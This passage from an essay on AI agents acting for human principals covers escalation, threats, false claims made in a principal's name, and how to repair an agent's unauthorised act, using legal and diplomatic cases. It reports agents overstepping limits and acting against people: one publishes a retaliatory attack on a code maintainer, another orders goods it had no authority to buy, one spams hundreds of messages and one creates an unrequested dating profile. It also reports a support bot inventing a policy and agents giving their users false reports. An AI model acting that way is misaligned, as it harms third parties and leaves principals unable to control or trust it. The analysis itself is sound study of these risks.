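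So the customer did not mean to start a dispute. There is no record of what Lemonade thought he meant, but it most likely took the objection as his, because the email disputing its decision was sent on his behalf. Lemonade may also reopen any claim that a customer contests, however politely. The outcome pleased him, which is a danger because people have little reason to restrain an agent whose accidental threats get them what they want. This account comes from a page of praise, where customers whose insurers reacted badly are unlikely to appear.

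There is much more evidence about Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post after he rejected its code. He had no doubt about the post's purpose. In a passage Willison quotes, he wrote that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation".

Shambaugh was much less sure about the owner's role. In an early follow-up, he wrote that a human might have ordered the attack or told the agent to retaliate when crossed, or that the agent might have attacked without being told to. He thought the difference mattered little to people in his position, since either way somebody could now harass thousands of strangers cheaply and without being traced.

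The owner then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the owner had set up the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent mentioned comments on its code, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints began, the owner's only guidance was "you should act more professional". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also a blunt rule against being unpleasant.

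Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had researched and written long posts faster than a person could, which supported the first explanation. But nobody could verify the owner's story, and the owner had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

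Shambaugh, the person attacked, eventually concluded that the agent's owner probably hadn't intended the attack, but he still asked the owner to shut the agent down. Reaching that conclusion took days of research and a confession, and most recipients won't go to that trouble. Other readers could side with the agent without knowing what its owner wanted. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog.

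Like USWest's bid on Waterloo, the blog post did the damage first, and the target then had to work out how to avoid more. It may also have put pressure on other volunteers, who now know that rejecting an agent's code can lead to a public attack. Schelling wrote about threats that "leave something to chance", in which one side creates a danger that it doesn't fully control. Anyone who runs an unpredictable agent unintentionally makes this kind of threat. An agent can also complain without going that far. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it.

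### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

A misread act can start a war between states. Scholars of war distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when the act was a mistake, such as a pilot straying across a border. It is inadvertent when leaders acted deliberately but didn't foresee that the other side would see the act as an escalation.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and accidentally flew over Soviet territory. The same day, American ships deliberately dropped practice depth charges to tell a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the crew apparently never received it. By some accounts, the captain thought that war had begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

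The escalation is accidental if the manager's agent threatens to close the account despite her ban, and inadvertent if it copies in her solicitor because she asked it to keep him informed. Software that holds back certain messages can prevent many accidents, but it won't stop the agent from copying in the solicitor, because the agent had permission to do so. Somebody therefore has to predict how the supplier will read the email. B-59 also shows that the explanation has to reach whoever receives the signal. The supplier's sales director may know that the firm's reminders are automatic, but the clerk who opens the fourth one needs to know it too.

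Removing people from a confrontation can calm it. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with national security professionals, who responded with more restraint to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that a pilot on board would have made a big difference.

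The side that lost the machine showed this restraint. By analogy, the manager may not mind much if a supplier is rude to her agent. The wargames don't show that people are equally relaxed when a machine attacks them, and Shambaugh wasn't. Leaders may also be more willing to send a drone than a pilot, just as the manager may let her agent chase a supplier she would have left alone.

### Language models in simulated crises

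Researchers have also let language models make decisions in a simulated crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

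Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave way. In 86% of the games, at least one action escalated further than the model had intended, and a rival who saw only the action would have no reason to think it was a mistake.

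These results are hard to reconcile with the strong preference for cooperation that CSIS found, but the tests were different. CSIS had models choose between responses to foreign-policy scenarios, whereas Payne's models faced an armed rival turn after turn. A model's behaviour in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which is another reason outsiders can't know an agent's disposition.

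We should be careful about applying such simulations to real crises. A model playing a president faces no real consequences and may identify the scenario as a game. Its training data also includes many novels and histories in which crises escalate. The designers decide whether nuclear weapons are available. Above all, the simulations measure what models choose, not whether a real government would mistake a model's move for a human leader's decision.

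### Drafting rules

Before an agent writes to a supplier about a problem, it should decide which of four kinds of message it is writing.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Who may send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | States a fact | "The 200 chairs due on Monday have not arrived." | The agent |
| Warning | Describes harm that will follow even though nobody chooses to punish the supplier | "Our staff move in on Friday and will have nowhere to sit." | The agent, after asking the manager |
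| Demand | Asks for something he owes, by a date | "Please deliver by noon on Thursday." | The agent, after asking the manager |
| Threat | Says or implies that she will impose a cost if he doesn't comply | "Deliver by Thursday or we close our account." | Only the manager |

"We would have to buy chairs elsewhere" is hard to classify. Schelling would call it a warning if the principal would buy elsewhere anyway because she needs chairs. But the supplier can't see her reasons and may well hear a threat, so the agent should treat it as one.

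Seven rules keep the first three kinds from turning into the fourth:

1. **Keep demands and consequences in separate messages.** "Please deliver by Thursday. Our solicitor has a copy of the order" contains no "or", but the supplier will add one.
2. **Ask who would cause the consequence.** "The account may be closed" sounds like a warning, but accounts don't close themselves. If the manager would be choosing to do it, the sentence is a threat.
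3. **Cut vague menace.** With phrases such as "consider our options" or "take this further", the supplier has to guess what she might do, and he may guess something worse than she has in mind.
4. **Copy in only people who have to act on the message.**
5. **Check for accidental retaliation.** Before the agent does anything that would cost the supplier money, it should check whether he has recently refused or disappointed the manager. If he has, it should ask her first and give him the real reason.
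6. **Count the reminders.** An agent can easily send one every morning, but the supplier will probably think that a person is getting angrier.
7. **Make it easy for him to say no.** "If Thursday isn't possible, which day is?" suggests that she wants a date and isn't planning a punishment.

An agent might draft the following email without using a single word from the manager's list of banned subjects:

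> We are extremely disappointed that our order has still not arrived. Unless this is resolved by Thursday, we will have no choice but to consider our options.

After these rules, and with the manager's approval, it would read:

> The 200 chairs due on Monday have not arrived. Could you deliver them by noon on Thursday? If not, which day could you deliver them?

If he doesn't reply, the manager may decide she does want to threaten him. Sometimes she more or less has to, since English courts expect a letter setting out the claim before anyone sues. She should write it herself and threaten only what she is prepared to do. She should also say what would make her stop, because a supplier who expects to lose the account either way has no reason to hurry. If she is tempted to offer to keep quiet about something embarrassing in return for her chairs, she should speak to the solicitor first, because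 in English law an unwarranted demand with menaces is blackmail.

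## Making factual claims in the principal's name

The redrafted email about the late delivery opens with "The 200 chairs due on Monday have not arrived." The agent's only evidence for this claim may be that nobody has filed a delivery note. If the chairs are in the basement, the supplier will waste a morning looking for a load he delivered on time, and he will blame the manager.

### How claims differ from commitments

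A principal can still fulfil a commitment her agent made by doing what it promised, but she can't make a false claim about existing facts true by trying harder. If the agent writes "We are a registered charity" to a supplier and the firm isn't one, the manager it acts for is responsible for whether the statement was true and for what the supplier did because he believed it.

The compensation differs too. If she breaks a promise to buy, the supplier can usually claim the profit he would have made. If he relied on a false claim, a court tries to put him where he would have been without it. Suppose he took 10% off the £60 price of each of 200 chairs because he thought he was dealing with a charity. He has lost £1,200 and may also be able to cancel the sale.

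A claim can also do harm without anyone agreeing to anything. An agent with no apparent authority to buy can't easily commit the manager to 200 chairs, but a supplier may still believe what the agent tells him about her firm.

Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, in English law, if a false statement leads the supplier to enter a contract, the firm has to pay for the supplier's loss unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract. A manager who never read the email would struggle to prove what she believed about it. Her best evidence would be the record the agent took the statement from.

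An agent bargaining for a discount may write "Another supplier has quoted £55" because buyers often say such things. If there is no such quote, the sentence is a false statement of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a rival offer. "Your price seems high" is much safer because it is only an opinion.

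### What Air Canada's chatbot told a customer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

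The chatbot's answer was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page that ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada would not refund the difference, even after one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing a loss by carelessly telling somebody something untrue. The claimant has to prove five things.

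| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed the customer a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another |
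| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare |

Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Linking to the correct rule therefore did not excuse the wrong answer.

The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and held the airline responsible for everything on it. The argument would probably have failed even if Moffatt had been chatting to a person, since companies are normally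 responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. His figures should give damages of C$670.88, because two of the totals are each off by C$10. The airline paid roughly what it would have paid if it had honoured the chatbot's answer. A company that misstates its own policy can therefore owe as much as if it had promised the terms it described.

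### How much weight the decision carries

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision, and other judges don't have to follow it. Rivers decided it from written submissions, and neither side had a lawyer. Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that Rivers explained so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada might have argued that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully, or that its website terms disclaimed liability. Sookman also relays a report that the chatbot did not use AI at all. If so, the decision mostly restates old law about programmed computers.

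Private-law scholars discussed the case by email a few days after the ruling. Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but Kelvin Low (2024) thought the passage on responsibility "must be correct", whether the technology behind a statement is predictable or random. The case seems to be good evidence that a company can't blame its chatbot, but weak evidence of how much care a company has to take.

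Two German rulings have since strengthened the point about blame. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither held that title. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court ordered the clinic to stop, although the judgment was not yet final. The judges rejected the defence that a chatbot is a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds this consistent with *Moffatt*.

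The other ruling, in June 2026, concerned the AI summaries in Google's search results. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026), the summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google left them uncorrected after the publishers sent a formal demand. Google said people know that AI makes mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The publishers had not relied on the summaries themselves but were harmed by what other people might believe, so a false claim can create liability to someone outside the conversation.

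A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, a user called Liang asked an AI about a university, and it invented a campus. When he proved the campus did not exist, the AI said it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that the AI could not form legally binding intentions and that its developer had not authorised it to express any on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that the judgment is final and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

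These outcomes can be reconciled by looking at whose information each AI was giving. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund rules, which a customer can fairly expect an airline to know, while Liang's AI described somebody else's university. The manager's agent will mostly describe her own firm, so her case is much closer to Air Canada's.

### The support bot that invented a policy

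A false claim can be expensive even if nobody sues. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool made by the start-up Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot named "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Sharon Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). No such policy existed, but the email, which eWeek quotes, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

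When the user posted the emailed reply on Reddit, others took it as official confirmation that Cursor had changed its rules, according to dev.ua. Many programmers work on several machines, and some announced that they were cancelling. Customers could have put up with a fault for a few days, but the reply presented the fault as a deliberate change, so they reasonably concluded that the company had chosen to make its product worse.

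PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy looks just like a real one when it comes through a company's own support channel, so customers have no way of knowing better. This is especially true of claims about what the principal has decided, because nobody outside the company can contradict them.

A Cursor representative replied on Reddit three hours later that the company had no such policy and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. The bot's name, Sam, had also implied that a person was answering, and Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot.

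### Claims made by ticking, signing and signing up

An agent can also make a claim without writing a sentence. Ticking a box marked "I have read and agree" makes both a claim and a commitment, but when the agent ticks it, the manager has not read anything. This seldom matters in an ordinary sale, because the terms usually bind her whether or not she has read them, but it does matter when the box is meant to make somebody read. If she hires a forklift to move the chairs and her agent confirms that she has read the safety instructions, the hire company will assume that someone in the building knows how to stop it.

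The statement "I am human" is false whenever an agent ticks the box, even if the manager has given it permission. She could tick the box herself and then let the agent carry on, but this would still mislead a website owner who put the box there to keep automated buyers out.

Programmers make a more formal claim when they contribute to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name, certifying that the contributor wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under an open-source licence. Git, the program developers use to record changes, adds this line if the command includes a two-character option. A coding agent on someone's laptop could therefore routinely certify legal rights in that person's name.

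*AI Coding Assistants*, in the current Linux kernel documentation, states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally make the certification the tag represents. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. If an assistant finds a bug, a person must send the report.

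For part of 2026, the project also required an "Assisted-by" tag on code written with AI, and the September version of the Linux kernel documentation still included it. But many contributors didn't know about the tag or left it out on purpose. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried one, although people believed AI use was far more common. Reviewers could therefore infer almost nothing from a missing tag about whether a contributor had used AI.

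Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the maintainers decided in October to drop the requirement. It is no longer in the current rules, but the maintainers still want to know how a contribution came about. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they would like this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. In a July discussion, the developer Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out that contributors are also asked, in a separate kernel document, to disclose their use of code-generating tools.

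So the project dropped a label it could not make reliable and kept the human sign-off. This seems sensible, because the sign-off identifies someone who will answer for the code whichever tool produced it. It doesn't guarantee that that person read the code, but people can certify things carelessly even when no AI is involved.

An agent can also make claims about its principal through its actions, as one did on a dating site. *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report that The Star carried that February, describes how Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates, though Luo had not asked it to. The profile described him as someone who would take you "on a midnight ride to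 watch the city lights".

A dating profile amounts to a claim that the person is available and wants to meet someone, regardless of its text. Luo said he was looking for love, so that part happened to be true, though he felt the profile did not show who he really was. If he had been married, his wife would have had little reason to think his software had created the profile. Anyone who matched with him would also have been pursuing someone who didn't know he had a profile.

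AFP found another popular MoltMatch profile that used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. The OECD entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes this profile to OpenClaw too. But Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her pictures. So her case is better evidence of how people use agents than of what agents do unprompted.

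### Three questions for every claim

The manager's instructions already limit her agent to an attached list of facts. Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and the agent needs a way to handle facts that aren't on it. For each claim, including one made by ticking a box, it should ask:

1. **Is it supported?** The agent should be able to point to a current record that establishes this exact statement. A guess that fits the facts is not support.
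2. **Is the principal willing to own it?** She should be content to see the statement above her own name, in front of this particular reader. Some true statements fail here, such as her maximum budget.
3. **Does it need a human's personal knowledge?** Some statements are true only if a particular person has read, seen, done or decided something. The agent must leave these to that person.

| Claim | Supported? | Will she own it? | Needs personal knowledge? | What the agent should do |
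|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our office is on the third floor" | Yes, by the lease | Yes | No | State it |
| "We can pay up to £60 a chair" | Yes, by her instructions | No | No | Leave it out |
| "Another supplier quoted £55" | Only if the quote is on file | Perhaps | No | Check the file, then ask her |
| "We are a registered charity" | No | No | No | Never state it |
| "Six chairs arrived with cracked legs" | Not until someone reports it | Yes | Yes | Ask whoever unpacked them |
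| "I have read the safety instructions" | No | Only if she has | Yes | Leave the box for her |

Asking the first question would have caught most of the false statements above. Software that compared the chatbot's answer with Air Canada's bereavement page would have found the contradiction. Cursor's bot could not have found a record of a policy that didn't exist. Luo's agent might have had some evidence that he was single, but his profile failed the second question because nobody had asked whether he wanted to make that public.

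The third question is about claims that searching cannot support. An agent may be able to find every licence that applies to a piece of code, but that doesn't entitle it to certify anything for the developer. It can prepare the evidence and let him sign the certification.

The manager can put the test into the agent's instructions like this:

> Before you state a fact about our firm, find the record that supports it and save a link to that record. If you can't find one, leave the fact out. Never cite a policy of ours to explain a problem unless you can find the policy. Don't tick a box or sign a statement about what a person has read, seen or done. Send the box or statement to that person to complete.

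The saved links would also help her firm if it ever had to show that it had reasonable grounds for a statement.

### Whether all this caution makes an agent useless

An agent that qualifies every sentence is tiresome, and customers soon stop reading the qualifications. Suppose a support bot answers 100 questions and gets five wrong. If it adds "This may be incorrect" to all 100 answers, customers can't tell which five to check. If it adds the warning to only ten, including four of the wrong ones, customers can use it to decide what to check, because four of the ten flagged answers are wrong, compared with one of the other 90.

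Blanket warnings may not protect the principal much either. Google argued that people know not to trust AI blindly, but this did not protect it. A vague hedge can even make matters worse, as "I believe we are a registered charity" still suggests that the firm is one.

The three questions don't require hedging of this kind. If a record supports the claim and the manager is happy to make it, the agent should state it plainly. If not, the agent should usually leave it out or find someone who knows. Some of the answers it withholds would have been right, and a customer who writes at midnight may have to wait until morning. For harmless questions, such as whether a chair will fit in a normal lift, a guess that the agent labels as a guess is better than silence. But the agent shouldn't guess about a company's own rules, because customers act on them. Cursor's bot could have written "I don't know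 why you are being logged out" with very little harm to the company.

Stating exactly what is missing also helps. The kernel's rules for AI assistants require an assistant that could not build or test a fix to say so explicitly, because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports". A maintainer who reads "I have not tested this" knows what to do next. The agent could likewise improve its email about the late chairs by writing "We have no record of receiving the 200 chairs due on Monday. Did your driver get a signature?"

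## Correcting an act the principal did not mean

An agent with careful instructions will still sometimes write something its principal never meant. Suppose the manager's agent, which may ask for holds but never buy, emails the supplier at ten on Monday morning: "We'll take 200 at £60." He replies "Confirmed". When she finds out, she should take six steps, in this order:

1. Stop the agent by cutting off its access to email and payments.
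2. Find out what it sent, to whom, and what each recipient has done as a result.
3. Decide whether to accept the act or reject it. Lawyers call acceptance ratification, and rejection is disavowal.
4. Tell the supplier promptly, by phone if possible, and confirm it in writing.
5. Offer to make good what he has lost.
6. Fix the cause, and tell him what has changed.

Stopping the agent comes first because it can quickly make things worse. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave his agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. If he had apologised to the first contact before stopping the agent, it would soon have messaged others.

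The principal should stop the agent without deleting it, because she will need its records. The owner of the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh deleted the virtual machine and server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). This ended the attacks but also removed evidence that might have supported the owner's claim not to have ordered them.

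For the second step, she should read the sent emails herself, since agents sometimes give their own users false reports. Only the supplier knows what he has done since then, so she should ask him. If she needs more than a few minutes to decide, she can ask him to do nothing further about the order until she rings back.

### How a principal accepts a deal by doing nothing

If a principal ratifies an unauthorised act, the law treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. Under the American Restatement, she can ratify it without saying so, through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that she consents. If the chairs arrive and she lets her staff sit on them, she has probably ratified the order.

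Silence can have the same effect when a reasonable person would have spoken up. Suppose she reads "Confirmed" on Monday, knows that the agent had no permission to buy, and says nothing while the supplier books a lorry. If the law let her wait, she could keep the chairs if the price rose to £70 or blame the agent and reject them if it fell to £50, and the supplier would lose in both cases.

Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so she doesn't ratify an order she has never heard of. She also has to accept the whole deal or none of it, so she can't accept the price and reject the delivery charge.

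If the firm's accounts software automatically pays the invoice before anyone looks at it, the manager has not knowingly accepted anything, but the supplier still sees that the firm paid. The supplier might also argue that the firm knew whatever its agent had logged. The manager should therefore block the payment as soon as she stops the agent.

The supplier may also want to back out. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), a man offered to buy a company's sugar works, and one of its directors accepted without authority. The buyer withdrew his offer, the company then ratified the acceptance, and the English Court of Appeal held that he was bound. The Restatement instead lets the third party withdraw at any time before ratification.

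Disavowal is weaker than ratification. If the agent had apparent authority, for example because the firm had paid for three earlier orders from the same account, the manager already has a contract. Disavowing the order then amounts to asking the supplier to release her. She is in the same position on the tool view, under which the email was hers all along.

### An hour later and a week later

Suppose the agent did write from that account, and the manager finds the email at eleven on Monday. The supplier has marked the chairs as sold but has not turned anyone away. She rings him and then writes:

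> At ten this morning our AI agent emailed you an order for 200 chairs. It had permission to ask for a hold but not to buy, and we have not decided to buy. Please cancel the order and put the chairs back on sale. If this has already cost you anything, we will pay for it.

He could refuse and claim his £2,000 profit, but he will probably let her off rather than pursue a possible future customer over an hour's inconvenience.

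Now suppose she finds the email a week later. The supplier has turned away a buyer who would have paid £60 a chair and who has since bought elsewhere. He can resell the chairs for only £54, which loses him £1,200, and cancelling the lorry costs £200. Her message has to deal with this:

> Last Monday our AI agent ordered 200 chairs from you without permission, and I should have caught it sooner. I understand that you have since turned away another buyer and booked a lorry. We would like to cancel. We will pay the £200 for the lorry and make up the difference if you have to sell the chairs for less than £60.

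Before sending this, though, she should decide whether she still wants to cancel. If she needs 200 chairs anyway and her best other quote is £57 a chair, keeping these costs her £600 more.

| | Cost of cancelling | Extra cost of keeping the chairs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an hour | Almost nothing | £600 | Cancel |
| After a week | £1,400 | £600 | Keep them |

If she doesn't need any chairs, she should cancel in both cases.

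A longer delay increases the expected loss because the supplier could turn a buyer away on any day. If there is a 20% chance that a rival buyer appears each working day, the chance that the supplier has turned one away is 20% after one day and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% after five. Reading the agent's sent emails every evening would therefore prevent much of the loss.

### Agreeing in advance who bears a surprise

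Firms that trade regularly can settle these questions before anything goes wrong. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms that businesses could put into a framework contract or the rules of an online marketplace. The text is a working draft dated 28 May 2026. The European Law Institute is developing the terms with UNCITRAL and has not yet adopted them.

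Under the basic term, whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what it does. The draft then offers four options for "unexpected outcomes".

| Option | When the user escapes | What happens without prompt notice | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whenever the outcome meets the contract's definition of "unexpected" | She still escapes | The user |
| B | When she could not reasonably have expected the outcome, objects promptly, and the other side agrees to release her | She stays bound unless the other side agrees | The other side, which can refuse |
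| C | When the outcome meets the definition and she gives prompt notice. She can also choose to keep the deal | The option doesn't specify | The user, who can keep lucky surprises and reject unlucky ones |
| D | When the outcome meets the definition and she gives prompt notice | She loses the right to escape | The user if she acts quickly, the other side if she doesn't |

Suppose the manager and the supplier have a framework contract that lets agents request holds but not place orders. Under option A, she can get out of the order even after a week, and the option does not require her to compensate him for the buyer he turned away. Under option B, he would probably release her after an hour, but not after a week unless she paid him. Under option D, she can get out of the order after an hour but probably not after a week.

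Option D seems the fairest of the four. The manager can read her agent's records and the supplier can't, so she should have to look for mistakes and report them. But the option doesn't define "prompt" or specify whether the time is counted from when the agent acts or from when she finds out. Firms that use it should add a deadline, such as the end of the next working day, and a duty to repay what the other side spent in the meantime.

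The definition of "unexpected" matters as much as the option. The draft offers three definitions: acts outside the limits in the contract, acts that the parties could not reasonably expect, and acts that depart from the user's own settings. The third is riskier for the supplier, who can't see those settings, although the draft also has a term requiring each side to set up its system in line with the contract. None of this helps a principal who merely regrets a poor deal, because Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner distinguish "unexpected" outcomes from "unwanted" ones.

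These terms bind only the firms that agree to them. If the manager has never dealt with a supplier, she has to rely on the general law, including UNCITRAL's article 8 in any country that enacts it.

### Why "the AI did it" is weak evidence

The supplier has no particular reason to believe the manager's explanation. A buyer who ordered the chairs deliberately and then found them cheaper elsewhere would also blame her AI, since that excuse is easy to make and saves her from admitting that she changed her mind.

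Suppose 25 buyers cancel chair orders and all blame their agents. In five cases the agent did order by mistake. Fifteen buyers have found the same chairs for £55, and the other five no longer need chairs. If the supplier knows only the excuse, the chance that a particular buyer is telling the truth is 5 in 25, or 20%.

If each buyer also has to pay him £1,400, the fifteen bargain hunters drop out, because switching saves them only £1,000. Five of the remaining ten are honest, so the chance that she is honest rises to 50%. Compensation is a costly signal here, and it also makes the truth matter less to him, since he no longer loses money if she is lying.

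The supplier needs evidence from before the order to tell the honest five from those who no longer need chairs. The manager could show him the dated instruction "Never place or confirm an order" and the log of what the agent did next. She could have edited a file on her own computer, so a copy from the company that runs the agent would be more convincing. An earlier message in the supplier's own inbox would be better still, for example if the agent had introduced itself to him with "I cannot place an order".

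A visible change helps for a similar reason. If the buyer takes away her agent's purchasing account and tells suppliers to accept only numbered purchase orders, she gives up some convenience, which she would have no reason to do if she were happy with how the agent orders. Telling a supplier "We have updated our AI's instructions" helps much less, because the supplier can't see the instructions and she can change them back in a minute.

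### How governments disown an envoy or a commander

Governments have the same difficulty when an official exceeds his orders. In April 1809 David Erskine, the British envoy in Washington, agreed that Britain would lift its restrictions on American trade, without securing the conditions London had told him to insist on. President Madison reopened trade in June, and hundreds of ships set sail. George Canning, the British foreign secretary, rejected the agreement and recalled Erskine, but Britain let American ships that had sailed in reliance on the agreement finish their voyages.

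This protected the shipowners better than it protected relations between the two governments. Madison restored the trade ban. The US government then stopped dealing with Erskine's successor, who had suggested that the Americans knew all along that Erskine was exceeding his instructions. The manager should therefore avoid telling the supplier that he ought to have known better, even if she thinks so.

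A government also weakens its disavowal if it has already celebrated the act. In November 1861, during the American Civil War, the US Navy captain Charles Wilkes stopped a British mail ship, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. The House of Representatives voted to thank him. The US government later told Britain that Wilkes had acted without instructions, and the crisis ended when the US agreed to release the prisoners.

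Sometimes a government keeps a deal but punishes the envoy who made it. President Polk had already recalled Nicholas Trist from Mexico when Trist signed a peace treaty there in February 1848. Polk was furious with him but found the terms acceptable, so he sent the treaty to the Senate. The manager can likewise keep the chairs and take away the agent's access to email.

Recalling an ambassador is a more convincing way to disavow an act than switching off an agent. A recall damages the ambassador's career and leaves his government without an experienced diplomat in the post, whereas a manager who switches off an agent can have another running within minutes. She therefore needs to rely more on compensation and records.

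Disavowing an official's act doesn't remove a government's responsibility for it. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey orders. But disavowal can change whether the other side expects the act to happen again.

### What happens when nobody repairs a mistake

The harm from leaving a mistake uncorrected is easiest to see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player using the well-known tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

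This works well until somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the manager and the supplier both play tit-for-tat, where cooperating (C) means dealing fairly and defecting (D) means letting the other down. In round 2 her agent defects by accident.

| Round | Manager, no repair | Supplier, no repair | Manager, with repair | Supplier, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | D (mistake) | C |
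| 3 | C | D | C | D |
| 4 | D | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | D | C | C |

Without repair, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. With repair, she accepts his retaliation in round 3 as fair and does not punish him for it, so they are cooperating again by round 4.

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes cooperate only half the time. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates in one round, and e the probability that a move comes out as the opposite of what the player intended. A player cooperates in the next round if the other has just cooperated and she copies him correctly, or if he has just defected and she makes a mistake:

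next p = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

The probability stops changing when next p equals p, which requires e × (1 − 2p) = 0, so p = ½ for any error rate above zero and below one. A lower error rate only slows the decline, because each round multiplies the gap between p and ½ by 1 − 2e. If one move in eight goes wrong, the players cooperate 88% of the time in the first round and 55% in the eighth. If one in a hundred goes wrong, they cooperate 57% of the time in the hundredth round.

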